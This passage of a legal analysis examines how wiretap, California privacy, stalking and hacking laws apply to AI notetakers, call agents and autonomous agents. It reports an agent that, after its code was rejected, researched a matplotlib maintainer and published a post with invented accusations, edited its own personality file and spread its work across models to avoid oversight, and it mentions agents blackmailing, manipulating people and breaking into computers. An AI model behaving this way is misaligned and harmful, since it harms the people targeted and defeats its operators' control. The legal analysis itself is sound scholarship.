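One hospital has already won on the evidence, not just on weaknesses in the complaint. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that a judge entered judgment for Houston Methodist after finding that it had not used Facebook's tracker for the purpose of committing a crime or tort. Plaintiffs who win a ruling on the pleadings may therefore still have to prove a company's purpose from emails, contracts and testimony.

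### Can training a model be the forbidden purpose?

*In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* raises the same dispute over an AI tool. Otter sells a notetaker, a program that joins online meetings and transcribes them. Justin Brewer, the first plaintiff, had no Otter account and says another participant's notetaker recorded him without his consent. In his complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), he alleges violations of federal and California law.

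Under the federal Act, the account holder's consent would normally be enough, so the plaintiffs rely on the crime-tort exception. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* describes their theory that Otter recorded people partly to train its AI without everyone's consent. IAPP's *Dressing old laws in class-action suits* explains that the torts could include intrusion upon seclusion and conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own).

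In August 2026, Judge Lee allowed the federal wiretap claim to proceed. She found it plausible that the interception furthered a tortious purpose, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*. O'Connell, who runs a consultancy for wealth managers, warns them strongly about the ruling but acknowledges that it is not a verdict.

The timing of training helps the plaintiffs. Facebook's tracker captures and sends data almost simultaneously, whereas a notetaker company can store a meeting and train on it months later. Training therefore looks more like the separate act that Judge Stearns could not find in *Goulart*. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that training on the recording is a tort, and that Otter made the recording at least partly to train on it.

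The unlawful-motive reading would make that very difficult. Otter could reply that it records meetings because customers pay for notes, and that improving its software is a sensible commercial aim. The purchasing assistant's deployer had a similar mix of purposes, since it ran searches for its customer and perhaps kept copies for itself. A test based only on the main purpose leaves out the second, even if only the second harms anybody.

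It is also unclear whose purpose matters when a customer switches on a tool that another company runs. Suppose a manager uses an AI notetaker to collect embarrassing remarks for blackmail. The manager has a criminal purpose, while the vendor only wants to supply a transcript. The exception depends on why the communication "is intercepted" but doesn't specify whose reasons count. It would be sensible to judge each defendant by its own purpose. The manager then couldn't use the vendor's innocent purpose as a defense, and the vendor wouldn't be held responsible for a plan it knew nothing about.

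### Training as ordinary business

In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (January 2026), a federal court in Illinois rejected a claim over AI call analysis without deciding whether anyone had a tortious purpose. A patient who phoned her dentist's office said nobody had told her that Heartland, the administrative company that answered the calls, used an AI service to record and analyse them.

The Act exempts a provider of a communication service that intercepts calls in the ordinary course of its business. Both sides agreed that the AI tool was a communication service. Cahoy, a lawyer who defends companies in privacy cases, reports that the court considered the automated analysis central to the service, and the use of call data to refine the AI "at minimum incidental" to providing it. The court also held that Heartland was not liable for simply using the service.

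Training on conversations supports the allegation in *Otter* that the company had a purpose of its own, whereas the court in *Lisota* treated it as part of providing the service. If courts follow the Illinois decision, AI companies could improve their legal position by making training a normal part of their products, leaving callers with little protection against a practice that has become common. But notetaker companies may not qualify as communication services, a question the *Lisota* court did not have to settle because of an agreement between the parties.

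### California's test for an eavesdropper

California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires the consent of everyone in the conversation, so the host of a meeting cannot consent on behalf of the guests. Section 631 of the state's Penal Code covers four kinds of conduct:

- intentionally tapping a telephone line or making an unauthorised connection to it
- wilfully reading a message, or trying to learn its contents, while it is in transit and without everyone's consent
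- using information obtained in one of these ways
- helping or employing someone else to do any of this

The statute does not treat a party to the conversation as an eavesdropper. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own telephone call and later played it to others, and a California court held that he had not violated section 631. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen to her call with her former husband without his knowledge, and the California Supreme Court held that he could pursue a claim against the listener.

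An AI service could resemble either the tape recorder in *Rogers* or the listener in *Ribas*. Federal judges in California have developed two main tests to decide which one it resembles.

Under the **extension test**, courts ask whether the vendor used the data for its own ends. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the software company FullStory recorded keystrokes, clicks and scrolling on Noom's website so that Noom could replay visits. Because nobody alleged that FullStory had used the recordings for its own ends, the court treated its software as an extension of Noom, much like a tape recorder Noom had bought.

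Under the **capability test**, a vendor counts as an eavesdropper if it could use the data for its own ends, whether or not it does. The court adopted this test in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), a case about similar software. It reasoned that a separate clause of section 631 already forbids using intercepted information, and that this clause would be almost redundant if a vendor had to use the data to count as an eavesdropper. In *Ribas*, the California Supreme Court had also not asked what the listener intended to do with the call.

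*Javier* replaces one question about what a company intends with a question about what it can do, as computing-power thresholds do in export control. This is attractive for general-purpose AI because a vendor may record a call before it knows whether it will use the recording to train a speech model, build a sales tool or do nothing at all. A court can apply the capability test from the first call, but it has little to examine under the extension test until the vendor decides.

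### Capability in the AI cases

In February 2025, the court in *Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to Google's AI for call centres, which gives businesses a virtual agent to talk to their customers. The plaintiffs had called companies such as Verizon and Hulu. Google said it did not train on the calls without its business customers' consent. But Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the court let the case continue because Google could use the data for its own benefit.

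The capability finding made it possible to treat Google as an outsider, but each claim still required its own state of mind. Gibbons Law Alert's *CIPA Litigation and the "Technological Capability" to Violate California's Privacy Laws* reports that two claims survived, one for "intentional wiretapping" and one for "willfully" trying to learn the contents of a communication.

Judge Illston, who later decided *Semien* and *Krzyzek*, set out this distinction more fully in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a pizza. She gave her name, address and credit card details to what she thought was Domino's, but ConverseNow's AI assistant was taking the order. The company's website advertised that the system learned from the millions of calls it processed each month, and its privacy policy mentioned using information to improve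 its products and advertisements.

Taylor argued that she did not need to prove intent, but Illston disagreed. To establish that the vendor is a third party, a plaintiff only has to show capability. The plaintiff must then show that the vendor intended to intercept the communication, meaning that it acted deliberately and not through "accident or mistake". Illston found that the complaint adequately alleged intent because ConverseNow had contracts with restaurants to answer their calls and had adapted its technology to Domino's systems.

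This makes the intent test fairly easy to apply to AI products. A judge can infer from a contract, a product description or the software's design that a company meant to listen, without evidence that any employee thought about Eliza Taylor. The same evidence is less useful for showing what the company meant to do with her call afterwards, but under the capability test the judge doesn't need to know that at this stage.

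The August 2026 ruling in *Otter* also allowed the main California claim to proceed, but it is weaker evidence for the capability test. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the court relied on allegations that Otter had actually retained conversations and used them to develop its models and services. Those allegations would also satisfy the extension test. Otter reportedly argued that it acted for the meeting host, not that it had recorded anyone by accident, so intent to intercept does not seem to have been the difficult issue.

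Plaintiffs often prove capability by pointing to use. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, the court accepted the capability test but at first found the allegations about a chat service insufficient. It let the case continue after the plaintiffs added details about how Salesforce used chats to train its AI. In 2026, a court dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, partly because they had not explained clearly enough what data Google accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*.

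*Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024) went further. A Capital One customer sued over a call-analysis service whose terms allowed Amazon to use conversations to improve its AI. The court let the claim proceed, noting "no evidence" that the service was incapable of using the data for other purposes. If that becomes the rule, a vendor might have to prove that it cannot use what it records, which is much harder than proving that it does not use it.

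The judges in *Ambriz*, *Taylor* and *Otter* had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true, so none of the capability rulings on AI tools is a final finding that the vendor broke the law.

### A kitchen fitter's notetaker

Suppose a kitchen fitter in Fresno meets a customer by video to discuss a quote. His AI notetaker joins the call, transcribes it as they talk and sends him a summary. The customer asks to pay in instalments because she has lost her job, which she has kept from her family. The fitter has agreed to the vendor's terms, but nobody has asked the customer for her consent.

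The vendor might train its models on the transcript, or store it in readable form and promise in its contract with the fitter never to use it for anything else. Or the software might run entirely on the fitter's laptop, so that the vendor receives nothing.

| Test | Vendor trains on the transcript | Vendor stores it but promises not to use it | Vendor receives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap Act, unlawful-act reading | A claim can proceed if the training is a separate tort and a purpose of the recording | The fitter's consent protects the vendor | The vendor intercepts nothing |
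| Wiretap Act, unlawful-motive reading | The fitter's consent probably protects the vendor, which mainly wants to sell notes | The fitter's consent protects the vendor | The vendor intercepts nothing |
| California, extension test | The vendor is an outsider and a claim can proceed | The vendor is an extension of the fitter | The vendor is not an outsider |
| California, capability test | The vendor is an outsider and a claim can proceed | The vendor is probably an outsider and a claim can proceed | The vendor is not an outsider |

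In the first two situations, the vendor plainly intends to intercept the call, since that is how the product works. The vendor that trains on the transcript faces liability in California under either test. The choice of test matters for the vendor that keeps the transcript but promises not to use it.

The fitter has his own legal problem under section 632 of the California Act, which prohibits people from intentionally recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent. Whether a communication is confidential depends on whether someone in the conversation could reasonably expect that nobody was listening in or recording. In *Taylor*, ConverseNow argued that pizza toppings weren't confidential, but Illston thought the caller's personal and financial details were enough at that stage. The kitchen customer has at least as good an argument that the conversation about her job was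 confidential.

Vendors often try to pass this responsibility to their users. O'Connell notes that Otter tells account holders in its terms to make sure they have the "necessary permissions". That may help Otter argue about who should have asked for consent, but it is not the customer's consent. The problem is worse when the tool never appears on the screen. According to Baird Holm, a July 2026 complaint against the notetaker company Granola alleges that its software captures sound directly from the user's computer without appearing as a participant.

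### The case against the capability test

Almost any cloud company can use data it stores in readable form. A business that hosts voicemail for a dental surgery could listen to the messages, and one that keeps backups of a law firm's video calls could train a speech model on them. Under a literal capability test, both could count as outsiders even if they have never looked at the data. The test would then cover much of the ordinary software industry, although it is meant to identify eavesdroppers.

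The treatment of contracts makes this more serious, because an honest vendor benefits less from promising not to use calls for training if the promise makes no difference. A company that respects its customers' privacy and one that sells their conversations could have the same status under section 631, although only the second would also violate the clause against using the information.

But the caller has good reason not to rely on a contract between two companies, because she usually cannot see it and they can change it without asking her. It would make more sense to distinguish promises from technical barriers. If a vendor encrypts recordings with a key that only its business customer holds, it lacks the capability to train on them. A binding contractual ban could count as evidence that the vendor lacks practical access, though it would not always be conclusive.

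Plaintiffs in federal court must also show standing, meaning an injury that the court can recognise. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a woman had not shown such an injury when Microsoft's software recorded how she moved around a pet-supply website. The court found the recording too unlike the privacy harms for which people could traditionally sue. The decision concerned a Pennsylvania statute, but the standing requirement also applies to California claims in federal court.

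*Smith v. Rack Room Shoes* shows how the need to show an injury can limit a claim based on capability. A tool's ability to collect data might satisfy part of section 631, but it did not establish an injury in that case. Judge Lin had accepted in 2025 that the crime-tort exception could apply to the shoe company's website tracking. In September 2026, she refused to certify a class because the plaintiffs had not shown that the trackers collected anything attributable to them during the relevant visits. Maatman and colleagues report that she also considered the presence of tracking software insufficient on its own when the information was not sensitive.

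Standing is less likely to defeat claims about private meetings. In *Otter*, Judge Lee found that recording, transcribing and retaining conversations plausibly caused an injury, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). The kitchen customer's remark about losing her job is much more like those conversations than like browsing for dog food. *Popa* also does not prevent plaintiffs from suing in California's state courts, which do not have to apply the federal standing rule.

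### Reading in transit and the reform bill

Even a vendor that counts as an outsider may not have read the communications while they were in transit. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), a woman sued a treatment provider after visiting its website, which used Facebook's tracking code. Judge Chhabria granted the provider summary judgment on her section 631 claim because the evidence did not show that Facebook's owner, Meta, had read or tried to read her communications in transit. Receiving the data and examining it afterwards was not enough. Unlike the rulings in *Ambriz* and *Taylor*, this one decided the claim on evidence.

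Chhabria's requirement would help a company that records a meeting and transcribes it the next day more than one that transcribes it live. The fitter's notetaker works during the call, and ConverseNow's assistant has to process an order before it can reply. In *Ribas*, the California Supreme Court wrote that a secret second listener could be a person or a "mechanical device", which makes it difficult for a vendor to argue that software does not "read" or "learn" anything as a human does.

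The timing rule can produce odd results, since a person who tells a colleague a secret probably does not care whether software processes it immediately or ten minutes later. But the rule usefully limits the capability test, because a vendor that could read a message has not necessarily read it. Chhabria called the statute's language "a total mess" and asked California's legislators to fix it.

In June 2025, the state Senate passed a version of SB 690 that would have exempted interception for a "commercial business purpose" from much of the Act. That would have made purpose central again, this time as a defence. A notetaker vendor could then have tried to justify recording and training as ordinary product development, even if the people it recorded had never agreed.

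The bill later became much narrower. Duane Morris' *Pixel Tracking Lawsuits Under CIPA Restricted by Passage of California SB 690* explains that the version legislators passed restricts private lawsuits over online tracking under section 638.51, which concerns pen registers, devices that traditionally recorded which telephone numbers someone dialled. Under the amended section, only California's attorney general could bring the covered claims. The change would not give the fitter's vendor a commercial-purpose defence to a claim under section 631, and the fitter would still have to ask his customer before he records her.

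## Stalking law: harassment by AI agents and the sale of spying tools

Wiretap law would not help the owner of the joinery, because the purchasing assistant took the owner's details from records and websites, not from a conversation. Stalking law seems to fit better because it covers people who follow, watch or pester a particular person, but the federal statute applies only to someone who means to do harm. An AI agent can now pester a person without anyone intending it to.

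### What stalking statutes require

The federal stalking statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 2261A*, has one part for stalkers who travel and another for those who use the mail, the internet or similar services. In an online case, the prosecutor has to prove three things:

- The defendant intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or to place them under surveillance for one of those ends.
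- The defendant used an online service, or something like it, to engage in a "course of conduct".
- That conduct put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or it caused, attempted to cause or "would be reasonably expected to cause" substantial emotional distress.

The first element is specific intent. The third is partly objective, because a prosecutor can rely on the distress that the conduct would be expected to cause, even if an unusually resilient victim did not feel it.

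Congress has expanded the federal stalking statute mostly by broadening the harms it covers. The 1996 version protected people who reasonably feared death or serious injury to themselves or their immediate family. The current version also covers emotional distress and fear for a pet or a horse, but prosecutors still have to prove the defendant's intent.

States define stalking differently. Alabama has two basic versions of the offence, according to the *Compilation of U.S. Stalking, Harassment, & Related Offenses* (2023), and Colorado's statute differs from both.

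| Statute | State of mind | Conduct and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, online | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate | A course of conduct that causes fear or distress, or could reasonably be expected to cause distress |
| Alabama, first degree | Intent to put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious harm | Repeated following or harassing, together with a threat |
| Alabama, second degree | An "improper purpose" | Repeated contact after a warning to stop, which harms the victim's mental health or makes them fear for their job or business |
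| Colorado, as courts applied it before 2023 | No awareness that the messages were threatening | Repeated communication that would seriously distress a reasonable person and does distress the victim |

Even the conduct element of stalking can contain a purpose test. Alabama defines a course of conduct as a series of acts that "evidences a continuity of purpose", which separates a human stalker's campaign from a few unconnected annoyances. An AI agent that responds to every setback with another hostile message also behaves consistently, but a court would have to decide whether that consistency shows a purpose and, if so, whose purpose it is.

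The compilation also covers "stalking by proxy", in which someone gets a third person to do the stalking. It lists nothing about this in Alabama's statute or published cases. A court might avoid the question of proxies by treating an AI agent as a tool, like a telephone. That approach works well when the user chose what the agent did.

### What *Counterman* requires for threats

Colorado's approach was partly overturned. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, and each time he opened a new account. Some messages were banal ("Good morning sweetheart"), others suggested that he was watching her, and one told her to die. She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. The trial judge found that a reasonable person would regard the messages as threats, but did not consider whether Counterman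 understood this, and a jury then convicted him.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), Justice Kagan wrote for a five-justice majority of the U.S. Supreme Court that Colorado had violated the First Amendment by convicting a defendant without proving recklessness. To punish someone for a "true threat" of violence, a state must prove that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the communications as threatening violence. The majority accepted that this requirement, which protects lawful speech, makes some dangerous threats harder to prosecute. It declined to require proof of purpose or knowledge, which would have made prosecution harder still.

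The ruling covers threats, but much stalking involves none. Justice Sotomayor made this point in a separate opinion (reproduced with the judgment on FindLaw). Counterman's offence combined threatening statements with repeated, unwanted, direct contact, and she thought prosecuting such conduct raised fewer free-speech concerns than prosecuting a single remark. She would have decided only that recklessness was enough in his case. It is therefore uncertain how far a state may still use a reasonable-person test against someone who sends 300 friendly messages to a woman who has asked him to stop.

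The justices had no reason to consider threats sent by AI agents. Under the court's approach, whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, not on what its author was thinking, so an AI-generated message can be a threat even if no human composed it. But the state must also prove something about the defendant's state of mind. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* describes the test as whether the speaker is aware that others could regard his statements as threatening violence. Someone who never reads what their agent sends is not aware of any particular statement.

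A court could instead consider whether the person knew, when starting the agent or letting it run, that it might well threaten somebody. This seems the better reading, because the risk can exist before the agent writes a threat. The reckless act would then be the decision to deploy the agent, and the defendant's logs, test results and any earlier complaints about the agent would matter more than the wording of the threat.

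### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, and by early 2026 they were receiving so many poor ones from coding agents that they required a human who could show they understood each change.

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how an agent called MJ Rathbun responded after he closed its request. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers with little supervision. It searched his record of contributions and looked for personal information elsewhere online. It then published a post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which accused him of insecurity and prejudice and presented invented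 details as facts. A second post listed lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh quotes their account in a follow-up post. They set the agent up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and told it to blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went online. After the agent reported the bad reaction, they wrote, "you should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the first post.

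OpenClaw gives each agent a file, called a "soul", that describes its personality in ordinary English. MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" when it was right, not to be an "asshole" and not to leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

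Nobody has verified the operator's account. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them, which supports the first explanation. But the operator could have sent it messages throughout that time, and there are no public logs of what they sent. These odds are one person's estimate, though he has examined the evidence closely and gives reasons against the explanation he favours.

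### Which element fails for whom

If an angry human contributor had written the same posts, a prosecutor could argue that the contributor wanted to intimidate Shambaugh into accepting the code. Two posts and some comments might amount to a course of conduct. Distress would be harder to prove. Shambaugh wrote that he could "handle a blog post" and found the agent's anger "almost endearing". He thought terror was the appropriate response, but mainly because of what similar agents could do to people with something to hide. The posts as he quotes them do not threaten violence, and much of their content criticizes a decision he made in public.

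So a human author probably would not have committed federal stalking either, which makes the incident by itself weaker evidence of a gap in stalking law than it first appears. The false statements might support a defamation claim.

The gap is clearer if the agent keeps going. Suppose it publishes a new attack every day for a month, writes to Shambaugh's employer and messages his relatives, while the operator pays no attention. A human who did this deliberately could well face prosecution, but when an agent does it, the elements of the offence are split between the agent and its operator.

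| Element | Operator who gave no such order | Developer of the model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to harass or intimidate | Fails, unless the operator found out and wanted it to continue | Fails, since nobody there had heard of Shambaugh | Fails in law, since the agent is not a legal person |
| Course of conduct | Doubtful, since the operator only set up the agent and sent short replies | Fails, since supplying a model is not conduct towards him | Present in fact |
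| Fear or distress | Probably present | Probably present, but too remote from anything the developer did | Probably present |

The operator comes closest to liability. Their instruction "You respond, dont ask me" sounds as if they would prefer not to know. But wilful blindness would require that they expected an attack, and nothing in their account suggests they did. Even if they had, wilful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, and section 2261A requires an intent to harass.

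An operator might have that intent without wanting the agent to attack anyone. In *Counterman*, Justice Sotomayor quoted a traditional definition of intent that, like tort law's, includes substantial certainty that the result will follow. Under that definition, an operator who watched the agent attack three maintainers in a row and then set it loose on a fourth might intend the fourth attack. MJ Rathbun's operator had no such history to learn from, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of this kind outside a laboratory.

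If the operator ordered the attack, which is less likely, the intent test works as it would for someone who hired a writer. But the order is hard to prove, because an operator who deletes the messages can claim that the agent acted alone, and there may be no witness to contradict this. Shambaugh argues that it matters little to the rest of us whether a few bad actors are directing agents or a few people are supervising them badly. He is probably right as far as his safety or reputation is concerned, but that distinction would decide a prosecution under section 2261A.

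The developer is further removed from the harassment. According to the operator, the agent switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it was doing. Each company might have seen only an ordinary request, such as to summarise someone's coding history or write an opinionated post. A developer may know from laboratory tests that agents sometimes turn to blackmail, and Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that agents in a UK AI Security Institute test created fake human identities to manipulate people. But that is knowledge of a general danger, whereas the statute requires intent towards "another person".

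A classification in the Harvard Gazette (2026) sorts AI agents into kinds of canine by how dangerous they are and whether they have an owner. One agent, which spread false rumours after someone rejected its code, is classed as a fox, meaning that it poses relatively little danger and has no owner. If that agent is MJ Rathbun, the label slightly understates the operator's responsibility. The agent did have an owner, who had set it up, could send it messages and could switch it off, but who was anonymous and paid it little attention.

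### People who use AI to stalk on purpose

Intent is much easier to prove when a person deliberately uses AI to threaten someone. Hsu (2025), in *A.I. Is Making Death Threats Way More Realistic*, reports that the activist Caitlin Roper received AI-made pictures of herself hanging from a noose and screaming in flames. If investigators can find the sender, they should have little difficulty establishing the state of mind, because hardly anyone makes and sends a picture of a named woman's death without realising that she may take it as a threat. The image generator affects how realistic the threat looks and how easily someone can produce it, but a person still chooses to send it.

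AI can make intent easier to prove, because a stalker who uses a chatbot often has to type out his plans, which he wouldn't have to do if he telephoned his victim. If the police can obtain a request for "twenty messages that will scare her", it is strong evidence that he meant to frighten her.

The same difficulty arises when the instruction is vague. Suppose a man's former girlfriend has blocked him, and he tells his AI agent, "Get her to talk to me again," then goes on holiday. The agent opens a new account whenever she blocks the last one, as Counterman did by hand. It also writes to her sister and then to her manager.

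The man could argue that he wanted to reconcile with her, not to harass her. If he had told the agent to keep writing from new accounts until she answered, a jury could easily infer that he chose harassment as his means, but he gave the agent only the goal. He is safer under the federal statute because he left the method to the agent. Colorado's statute fits his case better because the repeated messages would distress a reasonable person and did distress her, though the prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that he *made* the communications.

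Alabama's second-degree offence lies in between. If she had told him to stop before he started the agent, the prosecutor would have evidence of a warning and would not need to prove a threat or an intent to cause fear. The prosecutor would still have to prove an "improper purpose" and deal with the lack of any provision in Alabama law on stalking by proxy.

Federal stalking law also fits secret watching poorly, because it covers surveillance only if the watcher intends to kill, injure, harass or intimidate. A husband who reads his wife's messages every night to see whether she is having an affair may intend none of those things, and he doesn't want her to notice. He may well be violating the Wiretap Act, since he is deliberately monitoring conversations without the consent of anyone in them. But prosecutors can't pursue every jealous spouse, so it makes sense for the law to address the companies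 that sell spying tools to thousands of them.

### Devices "primarily useful" for secret listening

The federal rule for toolmakers, the U.S. Code's *§ 2512*, applies to anyone who intentionally makes, sells or ships a device while "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The mental element is fairly easy to prove because a seller who never thought about how the device would be used can still have had reason to know, a standard close to negligence. It is harder to prove that the design makes the device primarily useful for secret interception.

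The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1060* reports that Congress wanted to ban devices such as a transmitter in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links, staplers and cigarette packs. Congress did not want to ban the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although someone could point one at a neighbour's window. A disguise is good evidence of purpose because people rarely have an innocent reason to hide a microphone in another object.

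The section also bars sellers from promoting any device for secret interception, even if the device is not primarily useful for it. For example, a seller may not advertise the sports microphone for spying on the neighbours, although the microphone itself is legal.

Software has no cuff link to inspect. Bryan Fleming of Michigan sold pcTattletale, a program that recorded everything on the screen of someone else's phone or computer and sent it to the buyer as a video. In January 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count under section 2512. According to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*, investigators had plenty of evidence:

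- In a YouTube video, Fleming recommended the program for checking on a spouse and promised that "they won't be able to see it".
- He sent an undercover agent, who was posing as a marketer, a banner that read "#1 catch a cheater spy app".
- When the agent posed as a customer who wanted to install the program on her boyfriend's phone, he offered to help.
- He told a customer who was worried about her boyfriend's credit card statement that the charge could appear as a "generic computer scan".

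His website also warned users not to do anything unlawful. That evidently did not protect him, and it is hard to see why it should have, since he was helping customers hide their purchases.

CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* quotes the plea agreement as saying that the program let buyers "covertly and remotely monitor" a victim, and that Fleming advertised to people who wanted to spy on partners without their knowledge. Smalley's *First stalkerware maker prosecuted since 2014 receives no jail time* reports that in April a judge fined him $5,000 and gave him no prison time beyond one day he had already served. In the previous case, in 2014, the maker of the StealthGenie app also avoided prison but paid $500,000.

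Because Fleming pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether pcTattletale's design was enough to convict him without the banners and emails. This matters because the company had also presented itself as a vendor of "employee and child-monitoring" software, according to Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026). A parent may well be entitled to monitor a seven-year-old's tablet, and an employer to monitor a company laptop that its staff know is monitored.

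### Apps with a respectable use

A more cautious seller could offer almost the same software as Fleming but advertise it only for monitoring children. The program would run invisibly, supposedly so that a teenager couldn't switch it off. Even if half the customers installed it on a partner's phone, the seller would have a decent argument that the design was not *primarily* useful for secret interception, since it was at least as useful for parents.

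It is also unclear how to measure "primarily". CyberScoop paraphrases the offence as knowing that the device would be primarily *used* for secret interception, which would make customers' behaviour decisive and give sellers a reason to avoid learning about it. The statute's word is "useful", and it refers to the device's design. Under that wording, even a survey showing that 80% of customers spied on their partners would be only indirect evidence about the product.

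Many tools that a controlling partner might use are even less likely to fall under the statutory ban. Families use location-sharing apps to see when a child has left school. People use phone-finding services to recover a phone left in a taxi, and cloud backups to keep their photographs. All of these can reveal a great deal to someone who knows the victim's password. A location app may not intercept any communication, in which case section 2512 would not apply even if the app were designed for stalking.

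The test therefore works best against indiscreet sellers. The Record describes Fleming as "unusually public and direct". Investigators looked at more than 100 websites that sold stalkerware, but his was the first successful prosecution of an operator since 2014. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said many operators are outside the United States and beyond the reach of its authorities, so the wording of the statute only partly explains why successful prosecutions are rare. She also cited a survey that found 17 stalkerware products on the market in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. That decline is small, and the survey doesn't count ordinary apps that people misuse.

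A general-purpose AI assistant is an even easier case for the defence, because it legally resembles the sports microphone much more than the martini olive. Suppose a woman who knows her husband's email password connects his account to her assistant and asks for a summary each evening of anything that "sounds like another woman". The assistant is then monitoring his email for her. But the same product plans holidays and sorts invoices for millions of people, so nobody could seriously describe its design as primarily useful for secret interception.

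A company might build a narrower product on the same model, sell it as "an AI that tells you what he's hiding", hide the connection from the account's owner and disguise the credit card charge. Prosecutors could then assess that product rather than the underlying model. They could also use the advertising ban, which does not require them to show that the product is primarily useful for spying. This part of the law works quite well for general-purpose AI because it depends on what the company tells its customers, which is observable, rather than on identifying a single purpose for a model that has thousands.

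It does nothing about the woman's evening summaries, because the assistant's developer never advertised them. She may be breaking several laws herself, but she already has the assistant on her phone, while a pcTattletale customer had to look for a spying program and pay for it.

### Possible reforms

Legislators could judge agents' operators by a reasonable-person standard, under which the operator's wishes would not matter. In the month-long campaign against Shambaugh, a court would consider whether a reasonable person would have given an agent a public blog and a combative personality, told it not to ask questions and stopped reading its posts. But for threats, *Counterman* requires the state to prove at least recklessness, and the free-speech argument for that requirement could extend to other hostile posts.

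Such a standard would also be harsh on the first person to have a new kind of accident. Before February 2026, a hobbyist could reasonably have expected a bug-fixing agent at worst to fix bugs badly. After the publicity around MJ Rathbun, it is harder to believe that the next operator expected the same. Recklessness may be a better standard for a crime, because it covers an operator who has heard of the danger and carries on regardless, but not one who never thought of it.

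For toolmakers, legislators could replace the "primarily useful" test with a list of forbidden features. A list would be more precise than a test such as "capable of secret interception", which would be far too wide because it would cover phones, laptops and every AI assistant that can read email. Legislators could require any program that reports on someone's device to show that person a permanent notice, and could ban sellers from disguising the program or the charge for it. Fleming would have broken both rules, however he advertised his software. A prosecutor would not have to prove what parents, employers and spouses each wanted from the software.

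Some parents would object that a visible notice would lead teenagers to leave the monitored phone at home. Legislators could exempt young children's devices, but dishonest sellers could then claim that their tools are meant for those devices. The rule would also help little against general-purpose assistants, which usually have no hidden mode to ban. The woman with her husband's password doesn't need one, because the assistant works from her own phone. A notice from his email provider that a new program has access to his account would protect him better than any rule about the assistant.

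The most promising idea for agents is to require operators to stop them after a warning. Alabama already makes a warning an element of second-degree stalking. A similar rule for operators would require anyone who learns that their agent is harassing a person to stop it, and would make them liable for what it does afterwards if they don't. A hobbyist surprised by an agent's first post would not be liable for it. The rule would also avoid much of the argument about what the operator wanted, since a prosecutor could point to the warning and the agent's continued activity. It would have to leave out Alabama's "improper purpose" requirement, because an operator could otherwise claim to have acted out of scientific curiosity.

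In Shambaugh's case the duty would have begun early, when the agent told the operator about the negative reaction. The operator replied, "You should act more professional," but a reasonable version of the duty would have required them to take down the post and pause the agent until they understood what had happened. According to Shambaugh, the agent made no further attacks and published an apology, but the original post stayed online.

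The practical problem is delivering the warning. For days, nobody knew who the operator was. Shambaugh could write to the agent's account, but the agent's instructions were to handle such messages itself. Unless a message to the agent counts as notice to the operator, the rule would reward operators who let their agents handle their correspondence. But if every message counts, people could shut down useful agents with false complaints. The warning would therefore probably have to identify the victim and the harmful posts, and give the operator a short time to check.

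Kolt (2026), writing about agents in general, doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work when agents make decisions that people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to assign liability for them. For harassment, a modest first step would be to require a registered contact for every agent that can publish online. The hosting service could keep the operator's identity private but release it to a court, and could suspend the agent if nobody answered a warning. An operator who ran the agent from a home computer under a false name could still evade these measures, but would then find it harder to claim that the arrangement was an innocent experiment.

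## Computer crime law: AI agents that break in without being told to

In 2026, agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into real computers that nobody had meant them to attack. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly did this would be committing a crime. It is much less clear whether anyone behind the agents committed one, because the main hacking offences require that a person intended the access.

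### What the statutes require

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, describe several of its offences:

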